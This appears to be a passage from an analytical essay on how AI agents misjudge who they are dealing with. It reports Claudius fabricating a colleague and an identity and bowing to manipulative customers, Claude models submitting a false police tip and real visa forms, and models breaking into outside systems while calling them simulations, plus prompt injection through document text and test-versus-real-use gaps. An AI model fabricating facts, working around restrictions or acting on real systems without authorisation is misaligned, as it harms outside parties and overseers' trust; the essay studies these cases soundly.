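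On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius responded with annoyance and threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its first contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*.

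The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It eventually realised it was April Fool's Day. Claudius then wrote in its notes about a meeting, which also never happened, where security staff told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. It passed this explanation on to the baffled employees and went back to running the shop.

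Of the three questions about agents, Claudius first got wrong whether anyone was there. Sarah did not exist, and believing in her turned Claudius against a real partner. By the next morning, it was also wrong about its own identity. It recovered by inventing a second conversation, so the recovery doesn't show that it had become better at checking whether people exist.

Claudius may have invented Sarah in the same way that it invented a payment account, which it told customers to use for a time. Messages about restocking usually come from somebody with a name, so a model that makes up account details can also make up a colleague. On this view, Claudius produced a plausible sentence and then treated it as true, without misjudging any evidence about whether Sarah existed.

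Claudius's notes may help explain why it defended the invented story after an employee had corrected it. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context window, so Claudius saved important information in notes and looked it up later. If it saved an invented conversation, the note would later look just like a record of a real one. But Anthropic doesn't report that Claudius saved its invented conversation with Sarah, and says it doesn't understand what set off the confusion.

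The experimenters had also misled Claudius about who it was dealing with. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs posed as the wholesalers. Claudius was therefore wrong about who its suppliers were, however well it reasoned. It did discover some of the deception, including that it was using Slack when its instructions had mentioned email.

Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. They persuaded it to give them discount codes and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic's follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes these customers as mischievous. Claudius may not have seen that they were taking advantage of it, or it may have understood and given in anyway. Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. When an employee asked why it gave Anthropic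 staff a discount although they were 99% of its customers, it called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

After this first phase, Andon Labs gave Claudius more advanced tools, which Anthropic says made it more reliable. Anthropic had also suggested a customer database to help Claudius track its dealings with people. A list of known contacts would let an agent check a name like Sarah's before acting on it. But nobody identified the cause of the episode, so better reliability in general doesn't show that the problem has been fixed.

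### A tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models had acted on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real site when the model should not have. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and does not name the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia police confirmed that they were one.

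According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a police site for tips about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes its entry in the form: "I may have information regarding this case." It added that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank.

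The page gave no description of a suspect for anyone to match, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic found the case only in late September, when it rechecked its test results. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks after the tip. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

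The tip doesn't show whether the model missed an agent, that is, whether it treated the form as an exercise and overlooked the victim's family and the detectives who might read it. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it reported to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A model could do that whether or not it realised that a person would read the form.

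Instruction-following explains the tip at least as well. The model had to invent a task for the page and perform it, and the obvious task on a page that collects tips is to send one. Fabrication explains the wording, since a witness in a typical tip mentions someone who fits the description. Neither explanation requires the model to have been wrong about whether anyone was there, who they were or what they wanted, so the known facts don't justify attributing the tip to any of these mistakes.

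The researchers could get better evidence by rerunning the test with two versions of the page, identical except for a notice above the form. One version would have a notice that a detective reads every tip, and the other a notice that the form is for practice and nobody reads it. If the model submitted false tips only in the practice version, its choice would depend on whether it expected a reader. If it submitted them equally often in both, correcting its beliefs about the reader would not have prevented the original tip.

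Cross (2026) describes another case in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. A model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government visa form, but the practice page failed to load or the model closed it, and the model went to the real State Department site. It submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The model may have mistaken the real site for the practice one, and so been wrong about who would receive the forms. It may equally have known the difference and continued because it still had a form to complete.

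### Calling a real system a simulation

Anthropic has investigated what its models believed in four other incidents. During cybersecurity tests, models gained unauthorised access to outside parties' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have acted this way because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, which they had regularly written in their reasoning. By September, its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original records, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw, to test whether they would act differently. That month, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

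The results differed from model to model. After long testing, an internal research model concluded that the internet it could reach was a replica. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped immediately. This suggests that its error was about whether anyone was there, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the test network and shared the fictional target's name. This mistake about who it was dealing with led it to misjudge what the company would allow. The model went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised its actions, as one would expect if the mistake had been part of the cause.

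Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made the signs of a real environment clearer, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system.

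So Mythos 5 had evidence that real people were affected, and could recognize it when it had no task to finish. Anthropic attributes the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Both are alternatives to the explanation that Mythos 5 simply missed the people behind the systems. An agent that acts only because of a mistake should act differently once someone corrects the mistake.

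In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because that statement was true, the experiment can't show whether the newer models would have recognised real people as real or decided they were simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

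### Many writers in one text

In a more everyday confusion, a model takes a sentence in a document for an instruction from someone it should obey. A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens. An email assistant's input may include the developer's instructions, the user's request, messages from strangers, a web page and the assistant's own earlier replies. Only some of the people who wrote this text are entitled to tell the assistant what to do.

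Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a draft letter that contains a colleague's comment to the author, "Cut this to one page." If the assistant shortens the letter, it has mistaken a comment meant for the author for an instruction to itself, even though nobody tried to mislead it.

A human assistant would hear the request in the user's voice and see the comment in the colleague's handwriting, but a language model receives both as tokens in a single sequence. Developers insert markers to show where each contribution starts and ends, and they train models to give more weight to the developer and the user than to documents. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the user might have typed the same words as the colleague's comment as a request. The model computes each new word from everything before it, so the comment can influence the answer unless the model has learned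 to discount it.

The marker may also be thousands of words before the comment, so the model needs some way to track who wrote each part, perhaps like the labels Llama-3-70B used to track who had filled which cup. Quotations make this harder. If an email quotes a second email that quotes a third, a single marker around all of it shows only that it came from outside. The model can also mistake its own words for someone else's, as Claudius would if it read its own note about an invented meeting and took it for something a colleague had told it.

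An assistant cannot ignore every instruction in a document, because a user who writes "follow the steps in the attached file" wants it to obey whoever wrote the file, at least about those steps. The assistant has to work out both who wrote a sentence and whether the user wants it carried out. It has to be lenient enough to use the file but strict enough not to take orders from strangers. It can be stricter when the stakes are higher. For example, it could adjust the format of a summary without asking but check with the user before it deletes anything.

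In the letter example, a person wrote the comment, so the assistant made no mistake about whether anyone was there. It apparently mistook the colleague for the user, but it may instead have carried out the last command it read without attributing it to anyone. Researchers could test these explanations by keeping the comment the same and changing only its stated author. If the assistant obeyed the user, the colleague and a character quoted in the letter equally often, then who was speaking would not affect what it did. If it obeyed the user much more often than the others, it would be tracking speakers and sometimes getting them wrong.

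### Changing only what the model is told

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, ran an experiment on what models believe about the people testing them. They gave agents long tasks in which the agents had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models made the right decision less often in these tests than in comparable situations in real use.

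Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised success rates substantially when the stated purpose was correct and lowered them substantially when it was wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose unprompted also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

These models were usually good at noticing that there was a tester but misjudged what the tester wanted. Another, simpler explanation for this result is that stating a test's purpose nearly amounts to stating which answers will count as correct, which would help even a model that did not represent the tester. To rule this out, researchers could attribute the same purpose to different people, such as the tester and a bystander, and see whether the models gave it more weight when it was the tester's.

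The same approach would work for an agent's partner, which may be a person, another model, a copy of the agent or a script. In a standard game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The best choice can depend on who the partner is:

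- A script that always cooperates will never retaliate, so defecting earns 5 points every round and cooperating earns 3.
- A script that repeats the other player's last move punishes defection. Over many rounds, a player who always cooperates with it earns 3 points a round, while one who always defects gets 5 at most once and 1 after that.
- An exact copy with the same input and no randomness will make the same choice, so both earn 3 points or both earn 1.

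If a partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns p + 5 × (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. A copy might well match the agent's choice more often than that, while a stranger might not. Some decision theorists reject this calculation for a single round and would defect even against a copy, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice. Learning that the partner is a copy can therefore change one agent's behaviour and not another's, even when both have identified the partner correctly.

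To isolate the effect of identity, researchers could fix the partner's moves in advance, use the same list in every game, and change only the description of the partner. Any difference in the first round would have to come from the description, since the agent would not yet have seen the partner act. In later rounds, an agent that learned from behaviour should start to treat all four partners alike. It might even notice that the partners never reacted to its moves, which means that none of them is an agent by the causal test.

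A difference in the first round could still come from instruction-following. A model that reads "your partner is a person" may take this as a hint that the researchers want it to be nice. A control could mention something irrelevant about the partner, such as its location, to show how much any added detail changes the model's play.

In a second experiment, the agent would play 20 rounds against a real person or a real script, with no description of its partner, and then say which it had played. Its errors would be either false agents (scripts it called people) or missed agents (people it called scripts). The two error rates would give the agent's sensitivity and bias, as they did for the videos of girls and balls. Comparing its answers with its moves would show whether it acted on its own judgement.
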